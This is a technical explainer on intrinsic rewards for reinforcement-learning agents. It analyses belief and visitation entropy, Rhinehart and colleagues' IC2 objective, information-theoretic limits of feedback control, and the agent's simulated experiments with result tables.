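Active inference, which is built on expected free energy, has the same limit. In *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021) proved that minimizing expected free energy produces no exploration in linear-Gaussian systems. They also found that whether its information term alone produces exploration depends on how actions enter the dynamics.

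In the first experiment, actions add to a two-dimensional state. Moving the state by 10 in each direction instead of 1 did not change the information gain, but raising the variance of the action noise from 1 to 3 increased it. With the experiment's settings, the gain rises from 2 bits to 2.58, but the variance left in each coordinate also rises, from 0.75 to 0.83. The information term therefore rewards noisier actions, which the certainty reward penalizes.

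In the second experiment, actions multiply the state by 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. The information term favors 100 because that action spreads the possible states far apart, leaving more uncertainty for the next reading to resolve. A certainty agent would choose 0.1, which squeezes the possible states together, the continuous counterpart of merging. This leaves a variance of 0.50 per coordinate, compared with almost 1 after multiplying by 100. So a certainty agent can have a reason to exert control in a linear system with Gaussian noise if its actions do more than add to the state.

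### Sensors that work better in some places

Corva keeps the dynamics linear, and actions still only add to the state, but it makes the sensor noise depend on the state instead. Many real sensors behave this way. For example, a radio signal gets noisier with distance, and a camera captures less detail in the dark.

In the smallest example, the state has an estimated position of 0 and a variance of 1, and drift adds another 1 to the variance. The sensor noise has variance $1 + x^2$, where $x$ is the state's position. If the agent leaves the state alone, the noise variance is 1, and the reading provides 0.79 bits of information and reduces the state's variance to 0.67. If the agent moves the state to 2, the noise variance is 5, and the reading provides 0.24 bits and reduces the state's variance to only 1.43.

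With this sensor, a certainty agent keeps towing the buoy back to the receiver, because the variance of its belief settles at 0.618 when it holds the estimated position at 0, compared with 1.79 at 2. The towing looks like ordinary control to an observer, but the agent does it only to get better readings, and the buoy drifts as much at each step as before.

Corva proves that if such an agent can reach places with different noise levels, no Kalman filter whose noise settings are independent of the agent's policy can reproduce the agent's beliefs. If the sensor returns a single number, it follows that some actions provide more information than others.

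When the hidden state has several coordinates, different actions can leave exactly the same entropy. Suppose that an agent measures two coordinates, each with a predicted variance of 1, and can choose noise variances of either 1 and 2 or 2 and 1. The first choice leaves variances of 1/2 and 2/3, and the second leaves 2/3 and 1/2. The action changes which coordinate the agent knows better, but the total entropy is the same. A dual effect is therefore necessary for a certainty agent with Gaussian beliefs to prefer one action to another, but it isn't always sufficient.

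The proof relies on an approximate belief. When noise depends on the state, the exact belief is no longer a bell curve, so the agent in the paper approximates it by evaluating the noise at the agent's predicted position. Corva leaves open whether the exact belief would show the same dual effect.

The paper also includes a simulated maze in which a reward lies in one of two arms and a cue shows which. Two agents differ only in how they model the cue sensor. The first models the cue as clear only at close range, and the second models its noise as the same everywhere. Both head for the arm they initially favor, which is also where the cue is. The first agent reads the cue, learns that the reward is in the other arm, and moves there, while the second stays where it is.

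These agents have a goal as well as an information term, and they plan only one step ahead. When Corva moved the cue off the route, moving towards it was worth 1.72 nats (2.5 bits) to the first agent, compared with 4.49 nats (6.5 bits) for moving towards the expected reward, so the agent first moved towards the reward. An agent that plans one step ahead can't account for how knowing the correct arm would help on all later steps. Corva leaves open how long the planning horizon would have to be for the detour to be worthwhile.

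### Sensors that work only when the agent acts

In a system with bilinear observations, the action itself changes the strength of the signal. The reading is

$$y_t = (C_0 + C_1 u_t)\, x_t + z_t$$

where $C_0$ is the part of the sensor that works without any action, $C_1$ is the part that depends on the action, and $z_t$ is noise. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, show how badly the standard controller can do here. If $C_0$ is zero and the controller's first estimate is that the state is already at zero, it applies no input. That switches off the sensor, so the estimate never changes. In another example, the standard input exactly cancels $C_0$, and when sensor noise is low enough, this makes the expected cost worse than any slightly different input would.

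Choi, Dean and Sattar (2026), in *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations*, built a controller that plans over both its estimate and the covariance of its error. They tested it on two simulated systems, each with six state variables, three inputs and three sensor channels. One had randomly generated dynamics, and the other consisted of three separate position-and-velocity pairs. The passive part of the sensor was very weak in both. The controller looked 10 steps ahead in the first system and 15 in the second. The costs below are averages over ten runs of 300 steps:

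| System | Controller | State cost | Input cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | 124.67 | 2.38 | 127.05 |
| Random | Plans over covariance | 87.06 | 18.57 | 105.64 |
| Position and velocity | Standard | 876.22 | 53.93 | 930.15 |
| Position and velocity | Plans over covariance | 422.64 | 146.30 | 568.94 |

The new controller cut the total cost by 16.9% in the first system and 38.8% in the second. Its input cost was nearly eight times as high in the first and almost three times as high in the second, but better state estimates reduced the rest of the cost by more than that increase. Choi and colleagues tracked uncertainty in the position-and-velocity system, where the new controller's error covariance stayed well below the standard controller's throughout.

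Its advantage shrank when control inputs were penalized more heavily, when the passive part of the sensor was stronger, and when the dynamics were more stable, so that errors faded faster without control. The same factors determine whether the sea anchor is worth buying.

The controller's goal was to keep the state near zero with small inputs, so these results don't show what an agent rewarded only for certainty would do. The equations suggest that, if inputs weren't penalized, such an agent would apply the largest inputs it could to gain information and would have no reason to bring the state under control. This is because inputs affect uncertainty only by strengthening the signal, not by reducing the process noise.

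### Is low belief entropy a sufficient objective?

Rhinehart and colleagues' main idea is that rewarding an agent for low belief entropy is "sufficient" to make it both gather information and learn to control parts of its world. They qualify this in their closing discussion, saying that if the environment contains no sources of uncertainty outside the robot's own state, the certainty reward reduces to active state estimation, in which the agent acts only to keep track of things.

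The first statement is false as a general claim. The buoy with a uniform sensor gives the agent no reason to explore or to control. The unknown constant gives the agent a reason only to gather information. The tilting tray is the opposite kind of counterexample, because the robot can remove its uncertainty mechanically without sensing anything.

The qualification helps, but uncertainty outside the agent is not enough to produce control. The buoy is outside the agent and drifts at random, and towing it still achieves nothing. A storm on the horizon is also outside the agent, which can only watch it. Nor does the uncertainty have to be external if control includes the agent's own movements. A robot that loses track of its position because its wheels slip on gravel can drive on tarmac instead, which reduces process noise in its own state. Rhinehart and colleagues are mainly interested in control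 over other objects, which does require uncertainty outside the agent.

A more exact condition compares plans. Let $W$ be the lowest expected total of belief entropy and action costs that the agent can achieve over its horizon with a given set of plans:

$$W(\Pi) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \big[H(b_t) + c(a_t)\big]$$

Here $c(a_t)$ is the price of an action in bits, which is zero for the plain certainty reward. Where actions divide into looks and interventions, the best plan must include both if

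$$W(\text{all plans}) < W(\text{plans that never intervene}) \quad\text{and}\quad W(\text{all plans}) < W(\text{plans that never look})$$

The first inequality requires that watching leaves some uncertainty, and that the agent has an intervention which reduces noise or merges states enough to produce a net reduction in belief entropy within the horizon. The second requires that the agent can't do equally well by intervening without observing. The claim of sufficiency and its qualification are compatible because low belief entropy is a sufficient objective for both behaviors in worlds that satisfy both inequalities, and the first often holds because of uncertainty outside the robot.

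The simplest environment in the paper, TwoRoom, is built so that both are likely to hold. Two particles move around one of its rooms, and the agent sees only a small area around itself, so it can rarely watch both particles. The agent can "tag" a particle to stop it permanently, and then knows where that particle is without looking. But it can tag only a particle within view, so it has to find each one first.

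## From certainty about the world to keeping it still

If a clock's hour hand jumps to the next of twelve positions every hour, an agent that understands clocks has to read it only once to know where the hand is from then on. Its belief entropy then stays at zero, which earns the highest possible certainty reward, so stopping the clock would add nothing. Rhinehart and colleagues describe such an agent as "agnostic to future change" once it has made its world predictable. It is equally indifferent to random change it can see, such as a lamp it is watching flip on and off.

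Rhinehart and colleagues wanted an agent that resists change. They speculate that an agent that is good at preventing change will generally learn more complex behaviors. Their main objective is therefore to minimize visitation entropy, which is high whenever the world moves between states, even if the agent tracks those changes accurately.

### What visitation entropy adds

The visitation distribution gives the share of time that the world spends in each state:

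$$d(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(s_t = s)$$

$T$ is the number of steps in an episode, which is one full run of the environment. The probability is over all episodes that could occur under the agent's policy. For the clock, $d$ gives each position a probability of 1/12, so visitation entropy is 3.58 bits. For a lamp that is on half the time, the entropy is 1 bit, even if the agent always watches it.

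Visitation entropy contains belief entropy as one of its parts. If the agent's beliefs are correct, the probability of state $s$ at step $t$ equals the agent's average belief in $s$ at that step. So $d$ is the average of all the agent's beliefs, taken over steps and episodes. For any single belief, the definitions of entropy and KL divergence give:

$$-\sum_s b_t(s)\log_2 d(s) = H(b_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_t \,\|\, d)$$

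Now average both sides over steps and episodes. On the left, the average of $b_t$ is $d$, which turns the whole expression into $H(d)$:

$$H(d) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[H(b_t)\big] + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_t \,\|\, d)\big]$$

Visitation entropy is the average belief entropy plus the average divergence of each belief from the time-averaged belief. The certainty reward depends only on the belief entropy. The divergence is large when the agent is sure of different things at different times, as in the clock example.

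The distribution $d$ depends only on where the world actually goes, so this sum has an awkward property: looking at something can't lower visitation entropy unless the agent acts on what it sees. An agent that never looks at the flipping lamp has 1 bit of belief entropy and no divergence, because its belief is always fifty-fifty. Watching constantly moves that bit from belief entropy to divergence, so the total is still 1 bit.

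Rhinehart and colleagues say that minimizing visitation entropy gives an agent an incentive to reduce its uncertainty and to hold the world in the same few states. With exact beliefs, however, the definition rewards reducing uncertainty only when that helps the agent control the world. Searching may even increase visitation entropy, because the state can include the agent's own position, which changes as it walks around.

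### The same state every time, or any state that lasts

An agent can't compute $d$ while it acts, because $d$ averages over episodes that haven't happened. Rhinehart and colleagues replace it with the average of the agent's beliefs so far in the current episode:

$$v_t(s) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} b_k(s)$$

They note that the method could be extended to several episodes at extra computational expense. But the replacement also changes what the agent has a reason to do. Applying the same argument twice, first within an episode and then across episodes, splits visitation entropy into three parts:

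$$H(d) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}[H(b_t)]}_{\text{belief entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_t\|v_T)]}_{\text{change within an episode}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v_T\|d)]}_{\text{difference between episodes}}$$

The within-episode estimate, $H(v_T)$, contains the belief entropy and the change within the episode. It leaves out differences between episodes.

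Suppose a lamp is equally likely to start each episode on or off, and flips with probability 0.2 per step unless the agent clamps it. Over long episodes, four agents would get these figures, in bits:

| What the agent does | Belief entropy | Change within an episode | Difference between episodes | Visitation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Watches constantly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
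| Looks once, then clamps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turns the lamp off, then clamps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the agent that brings the lamp to the same state in every episode has achieved anything under the definition. But the agent that clamps the lamp in whatever state it finds does equally well under the within-episode estimate, because each of its episodes contains only one state.

The estimate can also reward the act of looking itself. If a lamp never changes during an episode and the agent never looks at it, the estimate is 1 bit. One early look brings the estimate close to zero. The definition gives 1 bit either way, because the lamp is on in half of the episodes. So the claim that low visitation entropy rewards gathering information fits the estimate better than the definition, at least for things that don't change.

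*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which the result depends on the order of averaging. An agent starts in a known state and is in one of two possible worlds. A "test" action leads to an end state that identifies the world, and a "random" action leads to either end state with equal probability. Nothing changes after that. The paper gives later steps less weight, using a discount factor $\gamma$, so the start state has a total weight of $1-\gamma$ and the end state has $\gamma$.

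With $\gamma = 0.9$, the states within any one episode have an entropy of 0.47 bits, whichever action the agent takes. Averaging the state distributions over episodes in a given world leaves the entropy at 0.47 bits for the test but raises it to 1.37 bits for the random action. An agent that minimizes the entropy of the average therefore takes the test, while an agent that minimizes the average entropy of single episodes has no preference. The paper is concerned with agents that maximize entropy, which take the random action and never find out which world they are in.

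The order of averaging makes no difference for an ordinary reward, where only the average of the episode totals counts. It matters for entropy because the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by optimizing the average over infinitely many episodes when only a few will count. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so the risk is greatest when there is only one. Their example is a robot that learns in a simulator and then works in the real world, where people often judge it on a single episode.

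The certainty reward avoids this problem because it depends on one belief at a time. Which version of visitation entropy is right depends on the application. A household robot that runs continuously for years has only one episode, and its owner may want the furniture to stay put without caring exactly where it stands.

### Four rewards

Rhinehart and colleagues built four intrinsic rewards from the agent's belief $b_t$, its running average $v_t$ and the transition rule $P$ of its learned world model:

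$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Certainty:}\quad & r^{\mathrm{c}}_t = -H(b_t) = \sum_s b_t(s)\log_2 b_t(s) \\
\text{State information gain:}\quad & r^{\mathrm{i}}_t = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_{t-1}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b_t \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid s, a_{t-1})\big) \\
\text{Niche creation:}\quad & r^{\mathrm{nc}}_t = \sum_s b_t(s)\log_2 v_t(s) \\
\text{IC2:}\quad & r^{\mathrm{IC2}}_t = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_t \,\|\, v_t)
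\end{aligned}
$$

IC2, short for "Intrinsic Control via Information Capture", is the paper's main reward. Niche creation measures how unsurprising the current belief is, given the agent's beliefs so far in the episode. It is highest when the agent has been certain of the same state all along.

Writing out the KL divergence shows how three of the rewards fit together:

$$\sum_s b_t(s)\log_2 v_t(s) = \sum_s b_t(s)\log_2 b_t(s) + \sum_s b_t(s)\log_2\frac{v_t(s)}{b_t(s)}$$

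$$r^{\mathrm{nc}}_t = r^{\mathrm{c}}_t + r^{\mathrm{IC2}}_t$$

The niche-creation reward is the certainty reward plus the IC2 reward, so $r^{\mathrm{IC2}}_t = r^{\mathrm{nc}}_t + H(b_t)$, where $H(b_t)$ is the belief entropy. Over a long episode in which the running average settles, the average niche-creation reward approaches minus the within-episode visitation entropy, while the average IC2 reward approaches minus only the part of that entropy due to change. Niche creation is therefore closer to minimizing visitation entropy than IC2 is, although the paper presents IC2 as a way of doing so.

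For the flipping lamp, the long-run rewards per step are, in bits:

| What the agent does | Certainty | State information gain | Niche creation | IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | −1 | 0.32 | −1 | 0 |
| Watches constantly | 0 | 0.72 | −1 | −1 |
| Looks once, then clamps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that never looks receives 0.32 bits of "information gain" although it has learned nothing, because the formula compares the new belief with a separate prediction from each possible previous state. The usual measure compares the new belief with the single predicted belief $\bar b_t$, and would give zero here. The two measures agree when the agent was certain of the previous state. Otherwise, the formula gives at least as much as the usual measure, and the excess can become very large if the model's transitions are nearly deterministic.

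In the IC2 column, the agent that never looks gets zero at every step, the same as the agent that has found the lamp and clamped it. Zero is the highest possible IC2 score. Both agents get it because IC2 rewards a belief for staying the same, even if the agent stays ignorant, and has no term that rewards a sharp belief.

IC2 can penalize an agent for finding something out. Suppose a lamp never changes, and the agent doesn't know whether it is on. If the agent never looks, its IC2 reward is zero at every step. If it looks at the second step, it becomes certain, but the running average of its beliefs still includes the fifty-fifty belief it started with. The reward is −0.42 bits at that step and −0.26 at the next, and the total reaches −1.50 by the tenth step. Niche creation gives looking the higher ten-step total, −2.50 bits against −10 for never looking.

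Rhinehart and colleagues added the bonus so that the agent would expand its current belief, which they expected to encourage exploration and help it find a broader niche, meaning a larger set of conditions that it can maintain. An agent rewarded for niche creation has a reason to stay in the first small, quiet area it finds. With the bonus, the agent is penalized less for encountering something it doesn't yet understand. They also suggest that the bonus explains why the IC2 agent looked for monsters more often than the niche-creation agent in a shooting game.

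That reasoning is plausible, but nothing in the formula limits the bonus to uncertainty that the agent will later resolve. The IC2 agents in the experiments did seek out moving objects and stop them. One likely reason is that their beliefs were rarely constant. An object that drifts in and out of view makes the belief alternate between certain and uncertain, which IC2 penalizes. An agent that looks at the flipping lamp on every other step loses an average of 0.64 bits per step. Clamping the lamp ends that loss, although never looking again would eventually end it too.

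### Maxwell's demon

The agent that brought the lamp to the same state in every episode used a switch that always turns the lamp off. Few things have such a switch. If the agent has only a toggle, it needs to know whether the lamp is on before it can be sure of turning it off.

Rhinehart and colleagues introduce this link between information and order with Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. In their version, gas molecules bounce around a box with two compartments connected by a massless door. The demon watches the molecules and opens the door only to let them through in one direction, until all of them are in the same compartment. (Maxwell's own demon sorted molecules by speed. Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that their version is closer to an engine proposed by the physicist Leo Szilard.) The sorted gas has lower entropy and can do work, for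 example by pushing a piston as it expands.

The demon seems to break the second law of thermodynamics by creating order without expending energy. Cao and Feito (2012) summarize the accepted resolution in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*. The demon has to record what it sees, and it has to erase those records to keep working in cycles. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature $T$ requires at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, and Charles Bennett pointed out that this requirement preserves the second law. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

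Rhinehart and colleagues expect an agent that minimizes visitation entropy to build up an equivalent of potential energy, as Maxwell's demon does, and so gain control over its environment. They call their treatment of this connection informal, and it leaves a large gap. Their objective uses the entropy of a learned model's states, but the model has no temperature, and they don't define what would count as work. The accounting of information does carry over from the demon, and control theory had already made it exact.

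### One bit of order for each bit sensed

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a feedback controller to Maxwell's demon and prove a limit on what it can do. Let $X$ be the state before the controller acts, $C$ the action it takes, and $X'$ the state afterwards. The controller may choose $C$ after measuring $X$, which control theorists call closed-loop control, or without measuring anything, which they call open-loop. The theorem is:

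$$H(X) - H(X') \;\le\; \Delta H^{\max}_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the entropy that the controller removes from the state. On the right, $\Delta H^{\max}_{\text{open}}$ is the most that any controller could remove without observing the state, and $I(X;C)$ is the information that the controller's action carries about the state. Each bit of this information therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond that maximum.

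Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a proof that takes only a few steps:

1. Group the possible cases by the action taken. Among the cases with action $c$, the state before the action has the distribution $p(x \mid c)$.
2. Within that group, a controller that looked has the same effect as a blind one that always takes action $c$ and starts from $p(x \mid c)$. So the entropy within the group falls by at most $\Delta H^{\max}_{\text{open}}$.
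3. Averaging over the groups gives $H(X' \mid C) \ge H(X \mid C) - \Delta H^{\max}_{\text{open}}$.
4. Knowing the action can't increase average uncertainty, so $H(X') \ge H(X' \mid C)$. Combining the two inequalities and subtracting both sides from $H(X)$ gives the theorem, because $H(X) - H(X \mid C)$ is $I(X;C)$.

Their example is the lamp with a toggle, modeled as a single bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip. Neither action merges states, so a blind controller can't reduce the bit's entropy. Choosing between the actions at random increases the entropy, unless the bit is already completely uncertain. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the bit only when it is 1, so the bit always ends at 0. If 0 and 1 were equally likely at the start, the controller uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy, which is exactly the limit. With a reset switch, the open-loop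 term would be 1 bit, and the controller would need no information.

However, a controller can gain information without reducing entropy. Touchette and Lloyd also consider a sensor that gives the wrong reading with probability $e$. If the controller acts on every reading as if it were correct, the bit ends up wrong with probability $e$. With $e = 0.1$ and a completely uncertain bit, the sensor provides 0.53 bits of information and the controller removes 0.53 bits of entropy. But if the bit was already 0 with probability 0.9, the sensor provides 0.21 bits and the same strategy removes no entropy, because the bit is just as likely to be wrong after as before.

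The open-loop term is a maximum over every possible starting distribution, including ones that the controller never faces. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, shows why with an environment whose state is a string of five binary digits. If the controller names the string correctly, the state becomes 00000; otherwise, it becomes one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose two strings are equally likely at the start. A controller that can see the string uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. A blind controller is wrong at least half the time, so it adds at least 2.48 bits. If the theorem used the blind controller's result for this starting distribution as its open-loop term, it would wrongly imply that the controller with a sensor must also add entropy.

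Because the term covers all starting distributions, the limit can be far from what a controller achieves. In another example from the guide, a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, and the best blind controller can remove 1 bit. A controller that sees four of the five digits removes 2.17 bits. The theorem implies that it used at least 1.17 bits of information, but it used 4.

### The state's entropy and the agent's

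The theorem limits changes in $H(X')$, the entropy of the state as calculated by someone who doesn't know what the controller saw or did. A certainty agent minimizes something closer to $H(X' \mid C)$, the uncertainty that remains given the agent's records. Touchette and Lloyd warn against confusing the two. They write that the system need not be stable even if $H(X' \mid C)$ is zero, and that the controller has to act on the system to lower $H(X')$.

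So the theorem doesn't limit the certainty reward, which an agent can maximize by watching a lamp and leaving it alone. It applies to visitation entropy, which depends on the states the world actually enters. Where no blind action merges states, an agent can make the world more orderly only by gathering information first. This links visitation entropy to curiosity, which is not part of its definition, but only indirectly, because the agent has a reason to look only if it can use what it sees.

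The theorem covers a single action, but keeping the world still takes many. Cao and Feito point out that when measurements overlap, each one counts only for the information it adds to the earlier ones. In the lamp example, an agent with a toggle can look at the lamp at every step and turn it off whenever it has come on. After the first step, each look provides 0.72 bits, which is the lamp's process noise. Over 100 steps, the agent needs about 72 bits to keep returning the lamp to the same state.

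Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, prove a continuous-time version of this result. To hold a system in a steady condition, a controller needs information at least as fast as the system's own dynamics would raise its entropy if control stopped. For a bit that flips at rate $\gamma$, keeping it at 0 for a fraction $\rho$ of the time requires at least

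$$(2\rho - 1)\,\gamma\,\log_2\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

bits per unit of time. Over the average time between uncontrolled flips, this comes to 0.49 bits for $\rho = 0.7$, 2.54 for 0.9 and 6.50 for 0.99. No finite rate is enough to hold the bit at 0 permanently.

To keep the bit at 0 for 70% of the time, the controller that needs the least information also sometimes flips a correct 0 to 1, at 0.43 times the natural flip rate. A controller that acted only when the bit was wrong would need more information to achieve the same result.

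These requirements apply when the controller's corrections are added to the system's own noise, but a clamp removes that noise. An agent that can look at the lamp, turn it off and clamp it before it flips again needs 1 bit of information at the start and none afterwards, compared with 72 bits for an agent that keeps correcting the lamp for 100 steps. An agent that minimizes visitation entropy therefore has good reason to prefer fences, locks and other permanent restraints to constant supervision, especially if its view of the world is limited.

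## The information-capture agent and its experiments

Rhinehart and colleagues tested their rewards in simulated worlds, using an agent that starts with no information about its surroundings and observes them only through images. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) first presented the system in a workshop paper, *Intrinsic Control of Variational Beliefs in Dynamic Partially-Observed Visual Environments*, and then in a full paper at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The system has three learned parts: a world model that turns images into beliefs, a control policy trained on one of the intrinsic rewards, and an exploration policy that collects data for the world model.

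### From images to beliefs

The agent has no access to the true hidden state $s$ and no list of what the world contains. Its model uses a latent state $z_t$ instead, so the belief $b_t$ and the running average $v_t$ are distributions over $z$ rather than $s$. The latent state consists of 16 variables with 16 possible values each. That allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ latent states, but a distribution that treats the variables as independent needs only 256 probabilities. The entropy of such a distribution can range from 0 to 64 bits. Nobody assigns meanings to the variables, so training determines whether any of them represents, for example, the position of a box.

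The model predicts and then corrects its belief, as an exact belief update does. To predict, a recurrent network (a network with a memory) takes the previous latent state and action and outputs 256 probabilities. To correct, a second network processes the new image and outputs 256 scores. The model adds these scores to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities and rescales. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so this step imitates Bayes' rule, with a learned score in place of the observation rule. For example, if a variable has two plausible values with predicted probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the image favors the first by 9 to 1, the corrected probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31.

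Each prediction starts from one previous state, but the agent isn't sure what that state was. It therefore carries forward five sampled states, weights them by how well they fit the model and the images, and uses the weighted mixture as its belief. Five samples approximate the belief only roughly when several objects are out of sight at once.

Rhinehart and colleagues train the model to maximize a lower bound on the log-probability of the images, given the actions:

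$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z_t \sim b_t}\big[\log p(o_t \mid z_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z_{t-1} \sim b_{t-1}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b_t \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\Big)$$

The first term measures how well the model can redraw the current image from the latent state. It rises as the squared difference between the redrawn and actual images falls. The second term penalizes differences between the corrected belief and the prediction. To do well on both, the model needs a latent state that contains enough information to reproduce what the agent saw and that it can predict from one step to the next.

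The penalty is the same expression as the reward for state information gain, so training the model lowers the quantity that an information-gain agent tries to raise. As the model learns, anything regular stops earning that agent much reward, and randomly moving objects become the main remaining source.

The bound doesn't directly score the belief about an object that is out of view. Tracking such an object helps only because it may reappear within the 50-step training sequences. Low entropy in the model's belief can therefore mean either that the agent has located every object or that the model has stopped representing some of them.

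### The control policy

The system stores every belief from the current episode so it can compute the running average $v_t$, which the IC2 and niche-creation rewards depend on.

The control policy is a small network with two layers of 128 units. It takes in the probabilities that describe the current belief and outputs a probability for each action. It learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, making actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The discount factor is 0.99, which makes a reward 100 steps away count for 37% of an immediate one. Training the policy doesn't directly adjust the world model, so the intrinsic reward can affect the model only through the data the agent collects.

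Two of the rewards depend on the running average, but the policy's input doesn't include it. The same action from the same belief can therefore earn different rewards early and late in an episode. Some later agents avoid this problem. For example, *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) includes a summary of the states visited so far in its agent's input.

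### Why the agent needs a second policy

An agent has no reason to control something its model doesn't represent. As Rhinehart and colleagues point out, Maxwell's demon would have no incentive to gather the gas molecules if it didn't know they existed.

In TwoRoom, one room contains moving particles and the other is empty. If an untrained agent happens to spend its early episodes in the empty room, the model learns to predict images of that room very well. The agent's belief is then sharp and steady, so the certainty and niche-creation rewards are both high, and the policy learns to stay there. As a result, the agent never collects images of the particles for the model to learn from.

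A separate exploration policy can break this loop. Its reward depends on an ensemble of seven versions of the model's prediction network, with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_7$. The system samples a latent state from the current belief and compares the log-probabilities that the seven networks gave it:

$$r^{\mathrm{e}}_t = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[\log p_{\theta_i}(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big], \qquad z_t \sim b_t$$

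The reward is high where the networks disagree. If all seven assign heads a probability of one half in a coin toss, the variance is zero, even though none of them can predict the toss. If some assign heads a high probability and others a low one, more data would help resolve the disagreement. The reward therefore approximates information gain about the model's parameters rather than about the current hidden state.

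Training repeats four steps:

1. Each policy runs for 20 episodes, and the system stores all the data.
2. The world model trains on a quantity of data equal to 5% of the store.
3. The exploration policy learns from its own episodes, using the disagreement reward.
4. The control policy learns from its own episodes, using the intrinsic reward under test.

The schedule allows up to 10 million steps, split equally between the two policies. With 100-step episodes, this comes to 2,500 rounds.

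The control policy never trains on the exploration policy's episodes. Exploration can teach the model that particles exist, but the control policy still has to learn from its own episodes that tagging them increases its reward. The argument for an exploration policy is convincing, but Rhinehart and colleagues don't compare the system with a version that lacks one, so the policy's effect is unmeasured.

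More recent evidence supports using disagreement to collect data. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards by how useful the resulting world models were for later tasks. Ensemble disagreement gave an average gain of 19.8% across nine settings, slightly more than the 17.7% for a simple prediction-error reward. Two ensemble methods that were more elaborate did no better, at 18.0% and 10.7%. The study's three families of rewards favor surprising or poorly understood events, rarely visited states, and actions with distinguishable effects. None of them targets low belief entropy or calm surroundings, and the study doesn't address whether disagreement helps an agent learn to calm its surroundings.

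### Four test worlds

Rhinehart and colleagues wanted worlds that the agent sees only in part, as images, and that contain moving things it can affect. Few standard benchmarks hide much from the agent, so they built several environments and adopted others. The main results come from four:

| Environment | Field of view | What moves | How the agent can control it | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
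| TwoRoom | 3×3 cells in a 5×5 area | 2 particles | tag a particle in view to stop it | 100 |
| TwoRoom Large | 5×5 cells in a 15×15 area | 5 particles | tag a particle in view to stop it | 100 |
| OneRoomCapture3D | first-person view of a large room | 1 bouncing box | tag the box when near it, or block its path | 150 |
| DefendTheCenter | first-person view of a circular arena | approaching monsters | turn and shoot | 500 |

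The field of view covers 36% of the area in the small TwoRoom and 11% in the large one. DefendTheCenter is an existing scenario in VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game *Doom*. The agent stands at the center and can only turn left, turn right or shoot, so it cannot choose to do nothing.

The team tested five rewards with the same system: certainty, state information gain, niche creation, IC2, and the sum of niche creation and information gain. For comparison, they trained one agent to minimize the surprise of its observations, using an earlier method called SMiRL, and another to maximize empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence its future observations. They also ran a random policy and an "oracle" with information that the other agents lacked. In TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D, the oracle was a script that went to the nearest moving object and froze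 it. In DefendTheCenter, it was a network that learned from the game's score.

The team trained each agent from three random seeds and evaluated it at 5 million environment steps, running 50 episodes per seed. They measured how many objects the agent stopped, how much it saw of them, and the entropy of the objects' true positions over an episode. The entropy measure uses the simulator's records, so an agent can't improve it by having a poor model.

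The experiments test the within-episode version of the objective, because entropy is measured separately for each episode and the particles start each episode in random positions.

### What the agents did

These are the average results for control:

| Agent | Particles locked, TwoRoom | Particles locked, TwoRoom Large | Time box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
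| Niche creation + information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| State information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| Observation surprise (SMiRL) | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Random | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

And these are the averages for how much the agents saw:

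| Agent | Particles visible, TwoRoom | Particles visible, TwoRoom Large | Box visible | Monsters in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 66% | 46% | 67% | 0.94 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 94% | 50% | 88% | 1.16 |
| Niche creation | 46% | 0% | 1% | 0.75 |
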